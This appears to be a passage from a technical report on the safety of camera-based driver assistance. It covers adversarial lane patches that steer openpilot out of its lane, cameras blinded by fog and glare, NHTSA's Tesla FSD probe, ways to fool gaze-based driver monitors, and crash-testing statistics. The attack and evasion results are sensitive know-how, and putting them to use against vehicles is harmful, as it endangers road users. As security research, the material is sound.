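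Sato and colleagues added the patch digitally to 80 recorded scenes and fed these to openpilot. They counted the attack as successful if the car would leave its lane within 2.5 seconds. At least 97.5% of attempts succeeded, in less than a second on average. By the formula above, a steady error of less than 0.4 degrees at the front wheels moves a car travelling at 65 mph 0.735 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds, which is the distance they required for success on highways.

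Simple painted lines did much worse on the same roads. The researchers tried every straight false line that would fit into a given area and counted the best result.

| Length of altered area | Success with a false line | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 2.5% | 66% |
| 24 m | 31% | 91% |
| 36 m | 54% | 100% |

Tencent's stickers covered less than 5 metres. An effective patch is as long as several cars and takes expert preparation, so a prankster with a few strips of tape is unlikely to succeed on a well-marked road, at least against openpilot.

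In a driving simulator, the researchers used a patch 70 metres long. The simulated car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from all 18 starting positions. They then tested a real Toyota Camry running openpilot at about 28 mph, feeding the false lane position directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it. AEB never braked. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane-departure warning stayed silent because it used the same false lane position as the steering.

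The Camry test therefore shows what happens once the network is wrong, but not that a real patch can make it wrong. The best evidence for that comes from a test in which openpilot's own camera filmed a printed road at one-twelfth scale. With the patch, the steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the researchers had designed the patch to produce. Without it, the command was 0.9 degrees to the right.

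All these results come from openpilot, whose code is public. A patch designed for one version of its network worked on other versions 63% of the time on average, but Sato and colleagues could not test it on Tesla's or General Motors' software. The sign attacks described earlier transferred about as well between research networks but mostly failed on production cars. Lane attacks may lose as much of their effectiveness on other makes of car.

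The researchers tested five standard ways of filtering the camera image as a defence, including blurring and compression. Settings strong enough to stop the attack also made the car leave its lane on unaltered roads. When the filtering was weak enough not to disrupt normal driving, at least 99% of attacks still succeeded.

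## Detecting that glare, fog or dirt has blinded the camera

Fog, low sun or a dirty windshield can remove a vehicle, sign or lane line from the camera image altogether, so that even an excellent network cannot detect it. In most of the failures described so far, a person looking at the image could still have made out the object that the software got wrong. The software therefore also has to detect when the image is too poor to act on, which is called degradation detection. In a camera-only car, this check uses the same image as the detection of vehicles, signs and lane lines.

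Detecting a blinded camera matters because the car should respond differently to an unusable image than to an empty lane. ACC accelerates to its set speed when the lane is empty, but when the image is unusable, the car should slow down, warn the driver, or both.

### Why haze is harder to notice than mud

Mud on the lens leaves a patch that stays in the same place while the rest of the scene moves, so a fairly simple program can find it. But passing such a check is weak evidence that the camera will recognize a hazard. The blocked-lens checks on the Ford in the Philadelphia crash gave normal readings, yet the camera never reported the stopped car as a threat.

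Fog leaves no such patch. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, adds artificial fog to clear photographs with a standard type of formula:

seen brightness = t × true brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness, with t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β describes how thick the fog is. As d grows, t falls towards zero and the object's brightness approaches that of the fog. The table uses β = 0.03 per metre, which gives a visibility of about 100 metres, and a dark car that differs from the road behind it by 100 of the image's 256 brightness levels in clear air.

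| Distance | Contrast remaining | Difference in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 74 |
| 25 m | 47% | 47 |
| 50 m | 22% | 22 |
| 100 m | 5% | 5 |
| 150 m | 1% | 1 |

Nearby lane lines still stand out, so lane centering continues as usual. Further away, the image fades into a smooth pale grey that looks much like empty road. Gentle ACC braking from 65 mph has to begin 141 metres before a stopped car. At that distance, the car differs from its background by one or two grey levels, which camera noise can easily hide.

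A detector that finds nothing in the grey area produces no low score that could alert the rest of the software.

Low sun causes glare near the horizon, where distant vehicles also appear. With the camera from the earlier examples, the tyres of a vehicle 100 metres away are only 12 pixels below the horizon. The rest of the image may be sharp, so a program that rates the whole image can easily rate it as acceptable. Aher tested three standard image-quality programs, and none gave a warning before a detector's accuracy dropped.

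### What a score of 0.9 means in fog

A network's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Scores can be calibrated overall but much too high in fog. Suppose engineers check 10,000 detections scored 0.9 and find 9,000 correct, exactly as the score predicts. If 9,900 of those detections came from clear weather, with 8,970 correct, and 100 came from fog, with 30 correct, then a score of 0.9 means a 91% chance of being right in clear weather and a 30% chance in fog.

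Engineers can correct miscalibrated scores by rescaling them to fit labelled images. In this example, rescaling on the full set would change nothing, because the overall figure is already right. To correct the scores for fog separately, they would need enough labelled images of fog, and software that recognises fog when the car drives into it.

Scores can be so far off because a network learns to separate the categories in its training images, and ordinary training includes no penalty for being confident about an image unlike any of them. In the weighted sum from the speed-limit example, the score depends only on how far an image lies to one side of the boundary between two answers, so an image can score high without resembling anything in the training set.

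Software can also measure unfamiliarity directly, by comparing a network's internal numbers for a new image with those for ordinary clear images. When Aher tested this measure, it gave some early warning but tracked the detector's accuracy only loosely, with a correlation of 0.60. An unfamiliar image can still be clear, such as one of a street full of carnival floats.

### A monitor trained on artificial weather

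Aher's own monitor is a separate network that estimates the severity of twelve problems in a single image, including fog, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens. Real driving images rarely come with such measurements, so Aher trained it on clear road photographs with artificial damage of known severity, from 0 to 1. A formula turns the severities into one health score:

H = (1 − s₁)^a₁ × (1 − s₂)^a₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^a₁₂

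Each s is a severity, and each a is a weight that Aher set higher for more dangerous problems. Because H is a product, one serious problem is enough to make it low. If the lens is completely blocked and nothing else is wrong, H is 0, whereas a plain average would give 11/12, or 0.92. Fog of severity 0.3, with a weight of 1.30, gives 0.7^1.30 = 0.63. Glare of the same severity has a weight of 1.65 and gives 0.56.

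Aher tested the monitor by making images steadily worse and comparing the severity at which H fell below 0.8 with the severity at which YOLOv8, a widely used detector, had lost a fifth of its accuracy. Seven of the twelve problems caused the detector to lose that much accuracy. The monitor warned earlier in all seven, by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. The detector's own confidence closely followed its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90, but gave no early warning.

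How much time a lead in severity gives the driver depends on how fast conditions worsen. If fog thickens steadily from nothing to its worst over 20 seconds, a lead of 0.5 gives the driver 10 seconds. If a cloud of dust does the same in one second, the driver gets half a second, well short of the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow for an average reaction.

The monitor also warned about the other five problems, which never made the detector fail. If a car slowed down or handed back control at every warning, drivers would soon stop trusting it, a risk Aher acknowledges. Surprisingly, glare was one of the five. The artificial glare may have been too mild, or the accuracy figure may have hidden the loss of the few objects near the light because it covers every object in the image.

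The monitor identified the weather in real photographs of fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. Those photographs include no measurement of how badly the camera was affected, so nobody has checked the health score on real images. The score also has no proven limit on its errors, unlike the runtime monitors discussed later.

Looking at several frames could help with a brief problem such as a flash of glare, because an earlier frame can fill in, but in a fog bank the earlier frames are just as poor. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) describes a test that separates these cases. It uses glare, tunnel exits, fog, rain and blocked lenses to spoil either the latest frame alone or all four frames in a driving network's input.

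### Flashing emergency lights

The lights on emergency vehicles can make the vehicles harder for a detector to find. After 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested how flashing lights affect detection.

Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic with its red and blue emergency lights off for 15 seconds and on for 15. They ran four publicly available detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they fell below 0.4. One detector gave the car a score of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

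In a recording of a blue light flashing about 1.3 times a second, the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. At 70 mph, a car covers 24 metres during each cycle. Because the confidence recovers between flashes, a tracker should in principle be able to keep following an object through the drops, but the three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried did not.

Darkness made the effect much worse. The researchers placed a phone camera five metres from a car with flashing lights and filmed ten videos as daylight faded. One detector's lowest confidence fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in the dark. With the lights off, confidence stayed high even at night, so the drop came from the combination of darkness and flashing lights.

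A lower confidence threshold would recover many of the lost detections but cause more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues instead built software that filters out the flare and adds a detector retrained on images with artificial emergency lights. In two of the detectors they tested, the software raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest values by 0.33, while processing 30 to 50 frames a second.

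The experiments do not establish what caused the 16 crashes, because they used a Tesla camera but not Tesla's detectors, which outsiders cannot obtain. However, NHTSA told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights.

### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a partial driving automation system, can detect when poor visibility has degraded its camera images. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it developed software to detect such degradation and sent it to new and existing cars.

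The first stage of the investigation ended on March 18, 2026. The closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine incidents, with one death and one injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions in which FSD warned the driver late or not at all. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

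Fog can hide the lead vehicle but leave enough of the nearby road visible for the image to seem usable. The car may then fail to detect the vehicle and give no warning that the camera is blinded.

On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. In the opening summary of that analysis, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated version of Tesla's degradation software and adds six recent incidents for analysis.

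Tesla began developing that update on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it, so most would probably have happened anyway.

As with the Ford reports, the nine incidents do not give a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

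### What has happened since March 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on July 2 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency treated two pieces of degradation software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", as classifiers. It asked for their thresholds, their true and false positives and negatives, and the number of training images showing fog, glare or airborne dust.

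NHTSA also asks whether changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility made the software miss more real cases. More than a thousand complaints about phantom braking give Tesla a strong reason to favour fewer alarms. The agency also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, which makes the alert easier to overlook.

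The request that drew the most attention is for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". According to the letter, the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) links the request to the removal of radar, which it reports went against the advice of Tesla's engineers. The internal document's title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

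Tesla had until August 12 to answer, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight requests, including those about the radar document and needless braking. The public may never see the answers, since Tesla sought confidential treatment for an entire earlier reply, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

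Tesla's public claims about its system are much stronger than NHTSA's findings. The agency asked Tesla to justify statements including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, its chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions". In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail that processing discards, but it could not recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum reading or from light that fog has scattered before it reaches the lens.

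Tesla has also argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, a news report on a separate FSD investigation. That defence is weakest in these crashes, because NHTSA says the drivers may not have known that the system could no longer handle the conditions.

The newest software could make a blinded camera harder to notice. The Chinese consumer site 极果 (2026) reports in *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况？* that some owners say the display in version 15 of FSD draws a clear road in fog they cannot see through. The software may be detecting more, but a clear display would look just as reassuring if the software had missed a vehicle.

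### What radar would add

Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so fog that scatters visible light barely affects it. Low sun doesn't blind it either, so radar might well have kept track of a moving lead vehicle that FSD lost.

Whether radar would have prevented the crashes depends partly on whether those vehicles were moving, which NHTSA does not state in its summaries. If they had stopped, radar would have had trouble telling them from bridges and signs, as it usually does with stopped vehicles. Both Fords in the fatal BlueCruise crashes had radar. Radar also cannot detect painted lines or read speed limits, so a car with a blinded camera could use radar to follow a vehicle but not to find the lane.

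Musk argues that adding radar is more dangerous than relying on one type of sensor, because conflicting sensors confuse the software. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated summary by 试驾备忘录 (2026), adds that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars before abandoning it. But according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), Musk acknowledged in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, and objected that no good enough radar existed. On that account, the dispute is partly about the quality of the radar available in 2021, and high-resolution radar has since become common.

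Detecting a degraded image can help settle conflicts between sensors. In the earlier sensor fusion example, the camera's 0.6 for "no vehicle" lowered radar's 0.7 for "vehicle" to 0.48. If the software detects that the image is hazy, it can halve the camera's 0.6 to 0.3 and count the remaining 0.7 as "don't know". The result for "vehicle" then rises to (0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.62. If the software ignores the camera completely, the result is radar's own 0.7.

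A car that brakes only at 0.8 would still not brake. Recognising that the camera is blind stops its output from wrongly preventing braking, but adds no new evidence. The designers would therefore also have to let the car act on radar alone in fog and accept more false alarms there.

A car without radar can still slow down. If its camera can reliably detect a stopped car only 50 metres ahead, the earlier formula for stopping distance shows that gentle ACC braking can stop it in time from at most 17.3 metres per second (39 mph), ignoring reaction time. 试驾备忘录 reports that version 15 of FSD changes how the car sets its speed in bad weather. Whether the chosen speeds are low enough depends on how far the cameras can detect a vehicle in fog, smoke and glare, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for those distances.

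## The driver as backup and the camera that watches the driver

Carmakers answer all the failures described so far by saying that the driver has to watch the road and take over when the car gets something wrong. Under SAE's definition, a Level 2 system has to recognise and respond to only some objects and events. On this view, a car that misses a stopped vehicle is working within its specification, and anyone who demands mathematical assurance of its camera network misunderstands the product. Ford tells Mach-E owners in the manual that the system is "an aid" and that they must keep their eyes on the road at all times.

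This argument is serious because a driver and software that fail in different situations can be much safer together than either is alone. A driver can recognise a mattress on the road without having it on a list of categories, and a strip of tape that makes a camera read a 35 speed-limit sign as 85 fools few drivers. Requiring proof could also delay features that already prevent crashes.

### When the car and the driver miss the same thing

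Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets 1,000 hazards, and that the software misses 10% of them and the driver misses 2%. Without the software, the driver would miss 20 hazards. If the software's errors and the driver's errors are independent, only 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2 hazards are missed by both.

But darkness makes hazards harder to detect for both the software and the driver. Suppose all the errors fall among 200 hazards met at night, where the software misses half and the driver misses a tenth. The overall error rates are still 10% and 2%, but there are now 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 hazards that both miss. If drivers also pay less attention because the car is steering, and miss three times as many hazards, that number rises to 30, which is more than the 20 a driver would miss without the software.

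If the software misses a share s of some type of hazard, the driver's miss rate can grow by a factor of up to 1/s before the benefit disappears. When s is 0.1, drivers can miss ten times as many hazards, but when s is 1, any increase in their miss rate adds to the danger. Above 65 mph, s is 1 for Ford's ACC with stationary vehicles, which leaves only AEB to make up for a distracted driver.

The argument therefore depends on how closely people watch the road while the car drives, and carmakers fit driver monitoring systems to make them watch.

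### A classifier pointed at the driver

The older method of monitoring drivers measures the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where they are looking. It also does little if the car allows long periods without detecting the driver's hands. On the trip that ended in the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB.

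In Ford's Mach-E, software also uses the steering-column camera's image to estimate the direction of the driver's gaze, then assigns that gaze to one of several zones, such as the front windshield, the instruments, the central screen or a side window. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the front windshield. Like a sign reader, the software is an image classifier that chooses from a fixed list. Its most dangerous error is to label a distracted driver attentive.

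A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds gets a visual warning and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. At 75 mph, a car travels 168 metres in the first five seconds.

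A forward glance of 0.2 seconds usually resets the warning timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time without triggering a warning.

The short reset also makes the timer sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. The car stores five gaze readings a second. Suppose it also makes five a second, and each has an independent 3% chance of being wrongly classified as "front windshield" while the driver is looking elsewhere. The chance that the timer runs for five seconds without a false reset is then 0.97²⁵, or 47%, so more than half of the warnings would come late. Requiring several forward readings in a row before resetting the timer would be a simple fix.

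### Three glances in San Antonio

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each glance at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for in-car displays.

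The NTSB cites a simulator study that helps explain why such short looks at the road were not enough. Drivers looked away, and when they looked back, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision. They took 2 seconds on average to respond after glances of more than 1.6 seconds, and collided more often, compared with 1.5 seconds and no collisions after glances of less than 1.1 seconds. People, like software, also have difficulty with rare hazards. In another experiment the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed 57% of the hazards, although these were sudden and obvious.

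The driver had also received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB added up the glances that triggered them and estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But the alert sounds only after at least five seconds of looking away, so most of the first glance came before those 30 seconds began. The minimum within that period is 10 seconds, still a third of the time.

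Euro NCAP's criteria are stricter. A car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or whose short glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30. The count resets only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. Under the three-second rule, the second San Antonio alert would have come two to five seconds earlier. It is doubtful that this would have saved the Honda's driver, since the actual alert already left the Ford driver eight seconds to react, and the Ford driver went back to looking at the screen.

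### Looking at a phone in front of the windshield

The Philadelphia driver received one alert, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, the system classified her as looking at the front windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand around a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone. Phone records rule out a call or text at that moment but not the use of an app.

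In November 2024, investigators tested whether the camera could make such a mistake. They put a driver in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford facility, matched his position to the image from the crash, and asked him to look at several points while they read the system's live output.

| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held upright | Phone held sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Front windshield | Front windshield |
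| Low on the windshield, left and right | Front windshield | Front windshield | Front windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left | Instruments | Instruments | Alternated between the two |

The camera placed the driver's gaze correctly whenever he looked at the car itself, apart from one borderline case. It failed when he looked at the phone, because a phone held in front of the windshield is in the same direction as the road. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

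Measuring the eyes more precisely would be a difficult fix. Eyes turn inward to focus on something close, but each eye turns only about 3.6 degrees for a phone half a metre away, assuming the eyes are 6.3 centimetres apart. This camera's gaze estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. Recognising the phone, or the hands holding it, looks more promising, and Euro NCAP's criteria include detecting phone use.

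The test used one car, one phone and one driver, a man three inches taller than the woman who crashed. It shows that the system can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road, but not whether it did so in Philadelphia or how often it does so elsewhere.

The NTSB estimates the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the state's legal limit of 0.08. Ford did not design the camera to detect impairment or drowsiness, and even a perfect gaze classifier would have rated a drunk driver attentive as long as she faced forward. A separate feature monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it is unavailable in hands-free mode.

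### Why supervising is harder than driving

Decades of research in several industries have found that people are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Studies of ordinary driving reviewed by the NTSB found that drivers were more likely to do other things, and looked away from the road for longer, when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. In one study of a system that requires hands on the wheel, drivers triggered a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

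Some drivers misunderstand what their system can do. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the make. But this kind of misunderstanding did not cause the crashes the NTSB has investigated. Drivers learn from experience that the car can handle a quiet, straight road, and they are right nearly every time. Other research has found that some drivers saw the hazard but did not act because they expected the car to respond, which a camera aimed at their eyes would not detect.

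Better automation can make this worse. Drivers did more non-driving tasks with newer systems that steered for longer without interruption than with older ones from the same manufacturer. In the earlier example, the improvement is lost if a better network halves the software's misses but drivers then miss twice as many hazards. A system that drivers trust therefore needs considerably better perception than one that merely assists them.

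Some designs keep drivers involved without watching them. If drivers can easily nudge the steering without switching the system off, the car holds its lane less precisely, and they pay more attention. However, this works only while their hands are on the wheel.

Ford deserves credit for limiting hands-free driving to mapped highways and for watching the driver's eyes, which the NTSB considers an improvement on checking the steering wheel alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

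Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to have systems that warn distracted drivers, but the United States has no equivalent standard. In letters sent on April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring that counts repeated short glances and can distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. It also asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

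### Tesla's recall and a jury's verdict

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot and driver engagement, EA22-002, led to a recall in 2023. Tesla changed the software to strengthen its warnings and checks on drivers, and the agency later opened a query into whether this remedy was adequate. The recall treated weak supervision of the driver as a defect in the car, which suggests that inattention is not solely the driver's responsibility.

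In 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida civil case about a fatal crash involving Autopilot, put most of the responsibility on the driver but held Tesla partly liable. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver admits having a duty to watch the road.

### What crash rates can separate

If drivers supervised reliably, cars with Level 2 should crash less than similar cars without it. The evidence of fewer crashes is much better for automatic emergency braking (AEB) than for Level 2. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) links equipment data to police reports from 16 states, covering 7.7 million vehicles in crashes. AEB cut crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead by 49%, and by 55% when someone suffered a moderate or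 worse injury. The reduction was 53% for newer generations and 44% for older ones.

The method compares each type of crash with control crashes that the feature should not affect. If cars without AEB have 500 front-to-rear crashes for every 1,000 control crashes, and cars with it have 255, the reduction is 1 − 255/500, or 49%. Using control crashes removes much of the effect of differences in how far people drive.

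These results support part of the manufacturers' case, since AEB prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes without any mathematical guarantee about its network. But AEB steps in only when a collision looks imminent, so it gives drivers little reason to stop watching the road. An average over all front-to-rear crashes is also weak evidence of how a system will perform when a car approaches a stopped car at 72 mph on a dark highway.

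PARTS found much smaller benefits for lane features. Cars with lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assist had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road. Cars that also had lane centering had 4.4% fewer, so there is no sign of an extra benefit.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) examined whether Level 2 as a whole reduces crashes. She compared Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation with otherwise similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The figures below are crash rates per mile relative to the cars without partial automation, so 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

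| Crash type | Highways with limited access | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Cars with Nissan's system crashed less often on highways, but their advantage was at least as large on slow local roads, where drivers rarely use the system. Something else about those cars or their owners therefore probably explains the difference. The cars may have had better headlights, since their advantage in lane-departure crashes was greater in the dark, or the type of person who pays for the option may crash less. Cicchino concludes that partial automation should be considered a convenience feature until strong evidence shows otherwise.

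Her study does not establish that Level 2 is useless, however, because the data record only whether a car had the system, not whether it was on. If drivers use it for a share u of their miles, and it multiplies the crash rate by r while it is on, the rate for the whole group changes by a factor of

1 − u(1 − r)

Owners of General Motors cars who used the company's Super Cruise system had it on for an average of 40% of the miles where it could operate. With u = 0.4, a system that halves crashes while in use gives a ratio of 0.80, and one that increases them by 40% gives 1.16. The BMW result is compatible with both ratios, so it doesn't rule out a large benefit or a considerable harm.

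There is some evidence of safer driving. In a study Cicchino cites, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually or with ACC in similar conditions. But less hard braking does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, and another study found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without the system. The Nissan and BMW systems were early designs, so newer ones may perform differently.

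Counting crashes that happen with Level 2 switched on would be more direct, but manufacturers do not hear about all of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Calculating a useful crash rate would also require the miles driven with the system on, separated by road type, because highways have fewer crashes per mile with or without it.

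## What road tests, crash tests and safety standards can establish

Fatal crashes are so rare per kilometre that test drives before a car goes on sale cannot show that its fatal crash rate will be low. Regulators and rating bodies therefore test cars in chosen situations on a track, and engineering standards guide how manufacturers design and check the software.

### The arithmetic of test driving

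Suppose a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of r per kilometre, each independent of the others. The chance that it drives n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the test has to be so long that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a fatal crash:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Ghalan and colleagues cite a highway with one fatal crash per 662 million km. A hundred test cars averaging 100 km/h day and night would need almost 23 years to cover three times that distance, or about 2 billion km.

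The published figure for this comparison is even higher, at 6.62 billion km. The 3/r rule allows no fatal crashes, so even a good car would probably fail the test. A car twice as safe as the average would have 1.5 fatal crashes in 2 billion km on average, and would have none only 22% of the time. A longer test can allow a few fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes during the test | Distance needed to show a rate below one per 662 million km |
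|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 billion km |
| 1 | 3.1 billion km |
| 2 | 4.2 billion km |
| 5 | 7.0 billion km |
| 10 | 11.2 billion km |

Over 6.62 billion km, a car twice as safe as average would have about five fatal crashes instead of ten. Even after driving that far, it would have only about an even chance of passing.

Tests must be longer on roads where fatal crashes are rarer. German roads as a whole had one fatal crash per 210 million km, so the same calculation gives a test distance of 2.1 billion km, less than a third of the highway figure.

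Other published estimates differ because they start from different rates and use different confidence levels. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes that human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours and that cars average 30 mph. It concludes that a car would need to drive 30 million miles to show that it is as safe as a human, and 30 billion miles to show that it is a thousand times safer. These distances are 1/r rather than 3/r, where r is the rate of fatal crashes per mile, so driving them without a fatal crash would give only 63% confidence.

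### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a car before its first test drive. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) combine this knowledge with road test results in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers are 90% sure a car has one fatal crash per 6.62 billion km, and think there is a 10% chance it has one per 662 million km. Each crash-free kilometre makes the higher rate slightly less likely. By Bayes' rule, its probability falls below 5% after about 550 million crash-free km, compared with the 2 billion km needed without prior knowledge.

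The saving depends entirely on whether the engineers were right to be 90% sure. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a conservative version of the method that avoids optimistic assumptions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares this version with several others, including the classical statistics in a well-known study by the research institute RAND. In an example with 43 deaths, every method requires too many miles to be practical. Good evidence from before the test drives is therefore very valuable, and a mathematical proof about the network could provide some of it.

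### Customers' miles

The argument applies differently to Level 2 cars, because customers together drive very long distances in them. If a million owners each drove 5,000 km a year with the system on, they would cover 6.62 billion km in about 16 months.

However, the crash rate over those kilometres reflects both the car and the driver. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, one fatal crash per 662 million km means one dangerous error about every 6.6 million km. Much worse software with more attentive drivers could produce the same crash record. That record is also available only after the cars are on the road.

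In the United States, even this record is incomplete. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with their systems on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. It closed that recommendation in 2026, classifying NHTSA's response as unacceptable. In its place, the NTSB recommended automatic notification of crashes and recorders that store alerts, faults and whether the system was on, but not mileage reporting.

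### What a software update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, a test drive is evidence only about the software running at the time. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) made this point about Google and Tesla, which were updating their software while their cars accumulated miles, so the newest version had driven much less than the totals the companies claimed. If a fleet covers 500 million km a month and is updated monthly, each version covers only a quarter of the 2 billion km.

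Earlier test results keep some of their value if a software update changes little. In ordinary code, an engineer can often show that changing one function does not affect the others. But retraining a neural network changes parameters that affect many of its outputs, so improving detection of trailers could worsen detection of motorcycles. Running both versions on the same stored images would reveal this loss if the images include motorcycles. Stored images are less useful for testing steering, because a change in steering also changes what the camera records next.

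Zhao and colleagues looked for a trend across software updates. They applied models of how software improves as developers fix faults to 51 months of data on human drivers taking over from Waymo's self-driving cars. Steady improvement is a reason to expect more, but an update can break the trend. A fall in one kind of error can also hide a rise in another, as with Tesla's phantom braking.

### Counting encounters instead of kilometres

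*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) warns that total mileage can mislead. If a car covers most of its test miles on the same quiet highways, each further mile adds less new evidence. In a test of whether a camera recognises stopped cars, the number of stopped cars it encounters matters more than the distance the car drives.

The rule of three also applies to encounters. If the software detects 300 stopped cars out of 300, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, which a determined manufacturer could collect. A short series on a test track is much weaker evidence, since ten successes in ten runs show only that the miss rate is below 26% for that target in that light.

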